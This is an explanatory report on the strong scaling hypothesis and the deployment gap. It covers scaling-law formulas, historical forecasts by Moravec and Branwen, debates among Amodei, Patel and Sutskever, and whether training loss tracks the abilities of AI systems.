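# The strong scaling hypothesis and the deployment gap: will larger AI systems alone bring transformative AI soon?

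## Scaling laws, general capability and deployment

The strong scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling up existing general learning methods, with no new basic idea, will produce human-level general capability, meaning the ability to do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled people. Many who hold it also forecast that AI will reach the necessary scale within years and transform the economy within years after that. The hypothesis and this forecast together make up the scaling view. Its main rival, the deployment-gap view, is that AI is strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder, and that wide use and economic effects lag behind capability by many years, perhaps decades.

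These views can overlap. Someone can expect machines as able as skilled professionals by 2030 and still expect the economy of 2040 to look familiar. To see where the views differ, a reader needs to know how developers build these systems, what they increase when they "scale" one, and what would count as a transformation.

### How developers build a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random in pre-training, the first stage of training. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large models repeat this process over trillions of tokens. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis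 Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the next item in the sequence is itself the right answer. The system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a recent model, lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-generated) data as training data.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 1.39 if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

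Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives a good estimate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, uses this rule. It counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter as each token passes through the model, then triples that total to include the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations a second.

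Pre-training produces a model that continues text, which differs from solving a problem or following an instruction. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training adjusts it towards those that scored well. Much of this work uses verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check easily and objectively, such as a sum with a known answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Mellum 2, explains that these tasks are preferred because the alternative is to train a second model as a grader, whose errors can overwhelm the training signal. Open-ended tasks, where a good result is a matter of judgement, have no such automatic check.

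Real pipelines have more steps than this. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the openly documented pipeline behind Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Between pre-training and reinforcement learning, its developers added a round of mid-training, an extension to longer texts, and fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, generating the attempts took more time and energy than learning from them. Mid-training may determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, science and code. It recounts an experiment in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong gains in Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama, whose mid-training lacked that material. Reinforcement learning seems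 to amplify habits that the model must already have, such as checking its own work.

The last input is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting. A model can write out long reasoning before answering, or try several solutions and compare them, and a user can pay for more of this without anyone retraining the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that many developers were using this practice by February 2026. Its summary adds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. "Scaling" in 2026 therefore covers compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and evidence that adding compute to one of these no longer improves results would not show that the same is true of the other two.

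### The GPT-3 formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. The first systematic ones for language models came in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found, for instance, that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Brown and colleagues then extended the trend in compute by another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. Their fit was

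L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days and L is the loss per token. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the same curve in a different arrangement, (C / 3.47 × 10^8)^(−0.048).

For GPT-3, C is 3,640. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* extrapolates to a thousand times more compute. C is then 3.64 million, the power comes to 0.484, and the loss falls by 28% to about 1.24. A loss of 1.73 is equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.24 to choosing among about three and a half.

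Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes very large increases in compute. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 10%, whatever the starting point, and halving it would take nearly two million times more compute. Whether anyone can supply increases of that size depends on chips, power and money. The regularity of the relationship impressed researchers in 2020 because they could use small training runs to predict roughly the loss of a much larger one. But the equation covers only loss, and there is no equivalent for what a model can do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat falling loss and growing ability as separate claims.

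The formula also cannot hold for ever. As C grows, L approaches zero, which would mean perfect prediction of text, but no human or machine can always know the next word a writer will choose. L must therefore level off somewhere above zero. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate that level for language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

### Size, data and the Chinchilla formula

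Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor in. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

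The published constants fit the data badly because the original paper had rounded them and the fitting software had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. Their version differs substantially from the original, with E at 1.82 instead of 1.69 and B at 2,085 instead of 411. Their other constants are A = 482, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

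The paper's main finding was that models like Gopher were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two penalties are about 0.08 each, which lowers the total only from 0.18 to 0.16. Yet Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a difference in ability that users would notice.

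In practice, this meant increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the older advice, a developer with ten times as much compute would have made the model 5.5 times as large but trained it on only 1.8 times as much text.

This correction is also an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for models the size of GPT-2 and four times as much for models the size of Google's PaLM. It required a better division of the compute budget, but no new kind of network. The strong scaling hypothesis allows for such improvements but holds that no new basic idea is needed. There is no sharp line between an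 improvement and a new basic idea, and people who disagree about whether "scale alone" explains an advance often draw that line in different places.

Both formulas are now out of date, but developers still fit curves of this kind to small runs to choose settings and forecast the loss of an expensive run. They often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. The forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's errors grew as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any scaling law as a local description of the data, not backed by a theorem.

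Scaling laws also cover only pre-training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared yardstick of progress, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own figures show that a model can have a higher loss than another and still be more capable. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than its GPT-4.5, at 0.902 against 0.876, but scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, at 149 against 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

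### Abilities, use and effects

Researchers could in principle establish human-level general capability in a laboratory, by comparing a system with skilled people on a long enough list of tasks. Transformative AI, however, is defined by its effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

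Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar, and people regularly mistake it for a lower one. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, both world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that AI was already changing how companies organised themselves, and that widespread surveillance was already possible given enough funding, but that these effects fell far short of Karnofsky's definition.

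AI could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky imagines systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but remain poor at much else that people do. Conversely, a system might match skilled people at nearly every cognitive task and still change little, because it costs more to run than they cost to employ, the law allows only licensed humans to do the work, or few organisations have adopted it.

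Karnofsky also offered a second, more detailed definition, which blurs this distinction. One way to meet it is for AI to be able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker. AI could meet this condition without anyone using it for those jobs. Karnofsky thought that a system meeting the second definition would quite likely, though not certainly, meet the first as well. Much of the dispute between the scaling view and the deployment-gap view is about how likely this is and how many years it would take. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in the first sense, which depends on effects.

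Deployment is the step between an AI system's capability and its economic effect. Suppose a system can read a small building firm's invoices and bank statements and prepare its tax return as accurately as a good accountant. A test on a few hundred old returns could demonstrate that capability. Deployment comes when firms hand over the work, which means connecting the system to their records, deciding who pays if the return is wrong, and perhaps waiting for the present accountant's contract to run out. The economic effect comes later, when accounts cost less to prepare, owners use the time saved to win new business, or accountants move to other work. Deployment does not guarantee this effect, since a firm saves no time if the owner checks every line the system produces.

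The deployment gap is the delay between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and AI doing that work widely enough to have a visible economic effect. We can't estimate its length from scaling laws, or learn from the habits of construction firms whether larger models will become generally capable. There are therefore two separate questions: whether scale is enough to produce human-level general capability, and how long the economic effects take once AI can do the work.

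## What the strong scaling hypothesis claims

The idea that computing power is the main thing AI lacks is about fifty years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec came to it in the early 1970s while trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. His laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the processing power of nervous systems and computers and looked at ways to connect many processors into one machine.

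His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for. He thought the computers of 1976 might reach that level with good enough programs. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins.

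### Hardware first

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movement a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

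His forecasts had changed a lot by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating the brain's computing power at one trillion operations a second in the 1970s, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. That forecast held up well. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Nvidia's A100 chip had a nominal price of about $10,000 in 2020 and performed 9.7 trillion high-precision operations a second.

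An A100 alone does not produce a human mind, and Moravec never thought hardware would be enough by itself. He saw increasingly powerful computers as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". His evidence was historical. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran at about one million instructions a second, and the field stagnated. Then the available power began doubling every year, and machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

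In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern he found across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, see quick gains, and then get stuck. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes them. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and that people should build in only methods of discovery, not what they have already discovered.

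Someone can accept all of *The Bitter Lesson* and still reject the strong scaling hypothesis, because the essay advises researchers on which kind of method to work on and does not imply that they already have the last method they need. Sutton seems to think they don't. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrases Sutton's objection to language models, which is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel.

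### Branwen's strong and weak versions

Gwern Branwen gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 came out. In the strong version, researchers first need an architecture, or neural network design, that can be made larger and works in much the same way on any kind of data. Branwen's examples are self-attention, the central mechanism in large language models, and convolutions, which are common in image recognition. Researchers can then simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its tasks and data. On this view, a powerful network is a weak one made bigger, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

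In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen says he used to find it ludicrous that a big enough computer would bring the right algorithm into existence. He changed his mind gradually, partly because he came to think that researchers find good algorithms by trial and error, which takes compute. He says residual networks, a design that made very deep networks practical, existed in 1988, but at so small a scale that people forgot them until 2015. If he is right, more compute produces better ideas as well as bigger models, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to progress.

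Branwen ascribed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It holds that researchers must invent and tune the right algorithms one at a time, in effect rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. It also holds that each module can then scale, and that no mysterious ingredient separates people from rats. Branwen guessed that this work would take DeepMind another decade or two. He was judging the laboratory from outside, and he notes in a later comment that Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group and set it to building a rival to ChatGPT.

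Under the weak version, progress is slow and visible, and a laboratory that owns most of the necessary components has a long lead. The strong version implies that a single training run can produce a large jump in ability, and that anyone with enough money, chips and data can catch up.

### Whether any result could refute it

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the labels "weak" and "strong" for different claims than Branwen does. Their weak hypothesis is only that loss falls as a power of training compute, as in the GPT-3 formula. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. A researcher at DeepMind, as Branwen describes it, could accept their weak hypothesis without accepting that one architecture is enough, so readers should check whether a writer uses "weak scaling hypothesis" to mean the loss curve or a research programme.

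They have no trouble with the curve. If more compute stopped lowering the loss, the weak hypothesis would be false. (They also give a range for the exponent, from −0.1 to −0.35, which would exclude GPT-3's own −0.048, so it is better to ignore the range.)

They object that the strong hypothesis has unpredictability built in. Under the definition they adopt, an emergent ability appears suddenly and at a point that nobody could easily have forecast. The hypothesis therefore gives no way to predict which abilities will appear, and if a larger model gains none, a supporter can always answer that the next one will. They also question the measurements. Sudden jumps may be an effect of how researchers score the tests, though this is disputed, and a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A high IQ score in a person goes with many other abilities, but they see no such pattern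 in language models.

Part of this applies to Branwen. He wrote that he didn't know what a model trained with up to a thousand times GPT-3's compute would learn, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either. His strong version also sets no limit on scale. One success would prove the claim that some amount of compute will be enough, but no number of failures could disprove it, since there is always a larger amount to try.

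But Branwen's version predicts where scaling leads, so it does not depend on the abilities being unpredictable. That prediction can be right or wrong even if nobody knows in what order the abilities will arrive. Similarly, nobody can say in which month a baby will first speak, but the prediction that it will speak by the age of five can still fail. The strong version, however, does not set a comparable deadline.

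Branwen estimated the required compute in a footnote. He guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, extended the scaling formula until the loss halved, and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 operations. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and it is certainly fragile, because the human figure is a guess from scattered benchmarks and the formula sets no lower limit on the loss. Still, a number like this makes the hypothesis testable. If developers trained a model at that scale, with data to match, and it could not do most skilled work, this version would be wrong.

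In the same essay, Branwen also listed ways the idea might have failed. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists. Networks might have kept absorbing facts without learning anything deeper, or levelled off at poor performance because abstraction needs a different architecture. An experiment could have shown any of these. In the interview, Branwen calls GPT-3 "the crucial test", because the results would have been unimpressive if scaling had been bogus. I would not put much weight on that, because he was looking back from 2024 and, by his own account, many researchers *were* unimpressed by the GPT-3 paper.

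Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the open-ended slogan, but their argument does not apply to a version that names a budget of compute and a standard of success. The worry about IQ tests also matters less if the standard is how well a system does work, although someone still has to choose which tasks count. They write that cognitive ability shows in reliable success in action, and an employer can check whether a set of accounts is correct without knowing what an IQ score means for a machine.

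### Five premises

The scaling view comes apart into five premises:

1. Loss keeps falling predictably as developers scale up training.
2. Falling loss brings general ability.
3. No further basic idea is needed.
4. Developers will reach the needed scale within years.
5. Transformation follows quickly.

The original hypothesis contains only the first three premises. Branwen made the timing depend on investment and hardware, and his footnote gives two possible dates that both assume those premises. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would reach his human-level figure in about 2027, though he noted that most people expected that trend to break. If developers instead waited for the price to drop to about $1 billion, the date would be 2038.

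He committed to even less on the fifth premise. In his follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he forecast "patchiness and abruptness in capabilities & deployment". He expected projects to stall because a key person left, management cancelled them, or the lawyers took a year. He expected no major progress in self-driving cars over the following two years, however good the models became, because cars could not run the largest models and the companies were risk-averse.

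Each premise needs its own evidence. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the hypothesis about a 51% chance and the whole scaling view about 33%.

People have argued about the third premise the longest. McCarthy rejected it in 1976, and it is also incompatible with the weak version of the hypothesis, which Branwen ascribed to DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the few people Branwen credited in 2020 with believing in scale. But in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would help but would not transform what models can do.

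Even if he is right, somebody might find the missing idea next year. Human-level capability would then arrive early, but the strong scaling hypothesis would still be false.

### What counts as scaling alone

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in February 2026, it listed about seven things that matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. Clever new methods, according to the document, matter very little by comparison. Even to the hypothesis's early supporters, scaling "alone" involved more than compute.

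Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks counts as scaling on this account, because earning a reward is one of the objectives on Amodei's list. Branwen was also already describing simple reinforcement learning on top of large networks in 2020, so neither of them broadened the idea later to fit what developers did. Since this kind of training aims at scores, the first premise has to cover predictable gains in scores as well as falling loss. When Patel said that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like those for pre-training, Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same kind of scaling on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks, with results improving with the logarithm of training time.

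The practice tasks are more of a problem. Some companies build separate environments to teach models particular office programs. If every skill needs its own environment, people are putting in knowledge by hand, as the researchers whose methods lost out did in Sutton's examples. Amodei says the aim is breadth. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised badly. GPT-2 generalised better after training on a wide sample of the web, and he expects broader reinforcement learning to have the same effect. Improvement on tasks that nobody trained the model to do would support his view.

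Tool use raises a similar question, since a calculator contains discoveries the model never had to make. But skilled people use calculators too. I would count tool use as scaling if a model learns when and how to use a tool through general training, but not if engineers have to write out the procedure for each job. Learning to operate an ordinary computer screen through such training would count. Amodei recalls that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in around fifteen months.

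Training a model on synthetic data that it generates itself is a form of scaling, because it turns compute into data. A Go program does this when it plays against itself, and Sutton treats self-play as a model of how to turn computation into ability. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes a version for language, in which a model invents hard questions and then trains on the answers it gives most often. Text that a strong model writes for a weaker one is poorer evidence for the hypothesis, since the weaker model may only be catching up to the stronger one.

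The hypothesis allows for algorithmic progress, which includes any new architecture whose results an older one could have matched with more compute. An architecture that kept improving where every older one had levelled off would be a new basic idea. Branwen thought that recurrent networks, an older design, would probably have worked in place of transformers, the design behind GPT-3, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. If so, the transformer was algorithmic progress. In practice, algorithmic progress and a new basic idea can be hard to tell apart, because nobody will pay for a run a million times larger just to see whether the old design catches up.

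One ability still in dispute is learning on the job, the way an employee improves over six months. Amodei thinks that broad training, together with what a model can learn from its input, may be enough without this ability, and that longer inputs might provide much of it anyway. Patel doubts that AI will change the world much without it. If transformative AI requires this ability, and the ability requires a new kind of learning algorithm, the third premise is false.

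Finally, suppose that a scaled-up model invents the missing algorithm. Strictly speaking, the third premise fails, since the world did need another basic idea. Yet people who had bet on enlarging known methods would have won. Moravec had something close to this in mind when he hoped to evolve algorithms on a growing computer. Sutton likewise wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". It seems fairest to count this as scaling when the model supplies the idea, but not when it merely helps people who would have had the idea anyway. Most real cases will probably fall between these two.

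### Early or late, short gap or long

Capability may come early or late, and the gap between capability and transformation may be short or long, which gives four combinations.

Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive soon and its economic effects to follow shortly after. In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would arrive in one to three. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five. His evidence for fast adoption was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He did not expect that rate to last, and described adoption as fast but not infinitely fast.

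Patel expects capable AI later than Amodei does, though he gave no date, and expects only a short gap between capability and deployment. He calls diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He argues that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a company can copy one that has proved itself, whereas every hire is a gamble. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel has tried for years to hand simple text jobs to language models, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and still hires people for them. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and don't improve with feedback as an employee would. Amodei attributes slow adoption in large companies to legal checks, security reviews and managers who need convincing. Slow adoption is consistent with both explanations, so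 it can't show by itself which is right.

It is harder to find anyone who clearly holds that capability will come early and the gap will be long. Branwen comes nearest. In 2024 he treated 2028 as a sensible planning date for human-level AI, and in 2022 he had written that most of what people imagined would happen within 10 to 20 years but not within two. He had also remarked that many businesses were still working out how to use a spreadsheet. But he was writing about unfinished research projects as much as slow adoption by customers, and 10 to 20 years is short compared with the time electricity took to spread.

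In its fullest form, the deployment-gap view holds that advanced AI capabilities will arrive late and then take a long time to deploy. Its best-known defenders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

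## Why larger-scale training might produce general ability

The second premise of the strong scaling hypothesis, that falling loss brings general ability, needs an argument more than the other two, because it isn't obvious why a program that guesses the next word should ever have to reason. *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains the best-known argument for it.

### From letters to reasoning

Branwen states loss in bits per character, which is the loss defined earlier but with a base-2 logarithm and averaged over characters instead of tokens. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible byte scores 8 bits, because a byte can take 256, or 2^8, values.

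The early gains come easily. A model that learns that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears every five characters or so, reaches a loss of about 5 bits. Learning which words exist and how plurals and punctuation work lowers the loss to 3 or 4 bits, though the output is still gibberish. The model then learns which words tend to appear together, so that "Washington" becomes a better guess somewhere after "Jefferson", and the loss drops below 3 bits. At about 2 bits, it can write "Jefferson was President after Washington", which is true, though it sometimes reverses the two names.

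From here on, the abilities people care about barely affect the average loss. If a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a seventy-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, guessing at random adds one bit in total, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Calling a character dead ten sentences after calling them alive raises the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen uses an estimate that people achieve about 0.7 bits per character. He thinks the gap between a good model and that figure consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as cause and effect, what other people are thinking, and whether ice cream melts in a freezer.

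Branwen argues that a network can't close the gap by memorising, because memorising takes up too much room. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so it memorises early in training. But there are 810,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers, and a dataset the size of the web contains sums of every kind. Past some point, the general method is the more compact way to predict them all. He thinks the same pressure gave GPT-3 its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability nobody had designed into it.

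Branwen says this argument never convinced him and felt like "a magic trick". Other algorithms also solve AI in theory, but they need computers bigger than the universe. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't show that real training can reach a loss that low. GPT-3's success persuaded him instead. His own numbers are another reason for doubt. If consistency across a page lowers the loss by only a ten-thousandth of a bit, training pushes a model towards it much more weakly than towards learning another million names and dates.

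*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimates the cost of those last fractions. In its setup, a judge reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, how much depending on the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss. A scientific paper is long, so the gap must be tiny if the judge is still to be unsure at the end, and under the scaling law tiny gaps are very expensive to reach. Liu's estimate was about 200 years of world GDP. Models now solve open problems in mathematics for a minute fraction of that. Either useful science is much easier than imitating scientists perfectly, or later stages of training add abilities that learning to predict text doesn't provide, and probably both are true.

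### GPT-3's loss in matching units

Branwen's essay also contains a mistake that others have repeated. It says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The GPT-2 figure is the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity, which was about 10. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose among.) The GPT-3 figure comes from the fitted formula, which appears to use natural logarithms. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these are standard for this measure. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so on the same scale the loss fell by 25%, from 2.30 to 1.73, assuming the test texts are comparable.

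The correction strengthens Branwen's argument. He asked what another 30% cut would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a cut of half. If GPT-3 gained that much from a cut of only a quarter, another 30% cut looks more promising.

Branwen's human benchmark has held up less well. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 in natural units equals 2.5 bits per token, or roughly 0.6 bits per character at the usual estimate of four characters per token in English. That is a little under the 0.7 he gives for people. Branwen had written that a model below 0.7 could replace humans in any text-writing job, and GPT-3 plainly couldn't. The human figure comes from people guessing letters in other texts, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 predicted better than they did. But a model and a person can reach the same average in different ways. The model knows far more names, dates and stock phrases, and predicting those well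 can offset a lot of bad reasoning in its average.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even when loss falls smoothly, some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called these abilities emergent. On a set of small sums, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

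Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p to the power 10.

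| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% has improved a lot, but it still scores very low under the all-or-nothing rule, so its next improvement looks like a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, including this one. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the measured improvement was gradual.

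They were right about the measurements, but the jump may still matter. One wrong digit makes a whole invoice wrong, so a customer who needs fully correct answers does see a useless product become a useful one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that test scores can be used to rank models but can't be used to measure how far apart they are, since a small step in score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, whether an ability arrived "suddenly" may depend entirely on the scale chosen to measure it.

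There has been little progress in predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures, which put GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but its forecast includes almost nothing about what those abilities will be.

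### Whether loss still tracks ability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, defends a modern form of Branwen's argument. He writes that most techniques in today's AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a huge body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a model that gives high probability to what comes next needs few bits to store it. OpenAI measures loss, or prediction error, on internal code that it keeps out of training.

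The trend in these figures partly supports the first premise, that loss keeps falling as training grows. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pre-training hasn't levelled off, but he would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. Testing the scaling hypothesis requires that chart, because a plot against dates shows that loss is falling but not that bigger training runs caused the fall.

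The LessWrong commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the sudden drop as at least partly a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and once it fixed the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects instead that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. One version of this worry is that recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives some reason to discount that version. He measured open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the choice of data made little difference to his results.

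The years before the drop are harder to explain if loss measures ability. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score by any model on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning.

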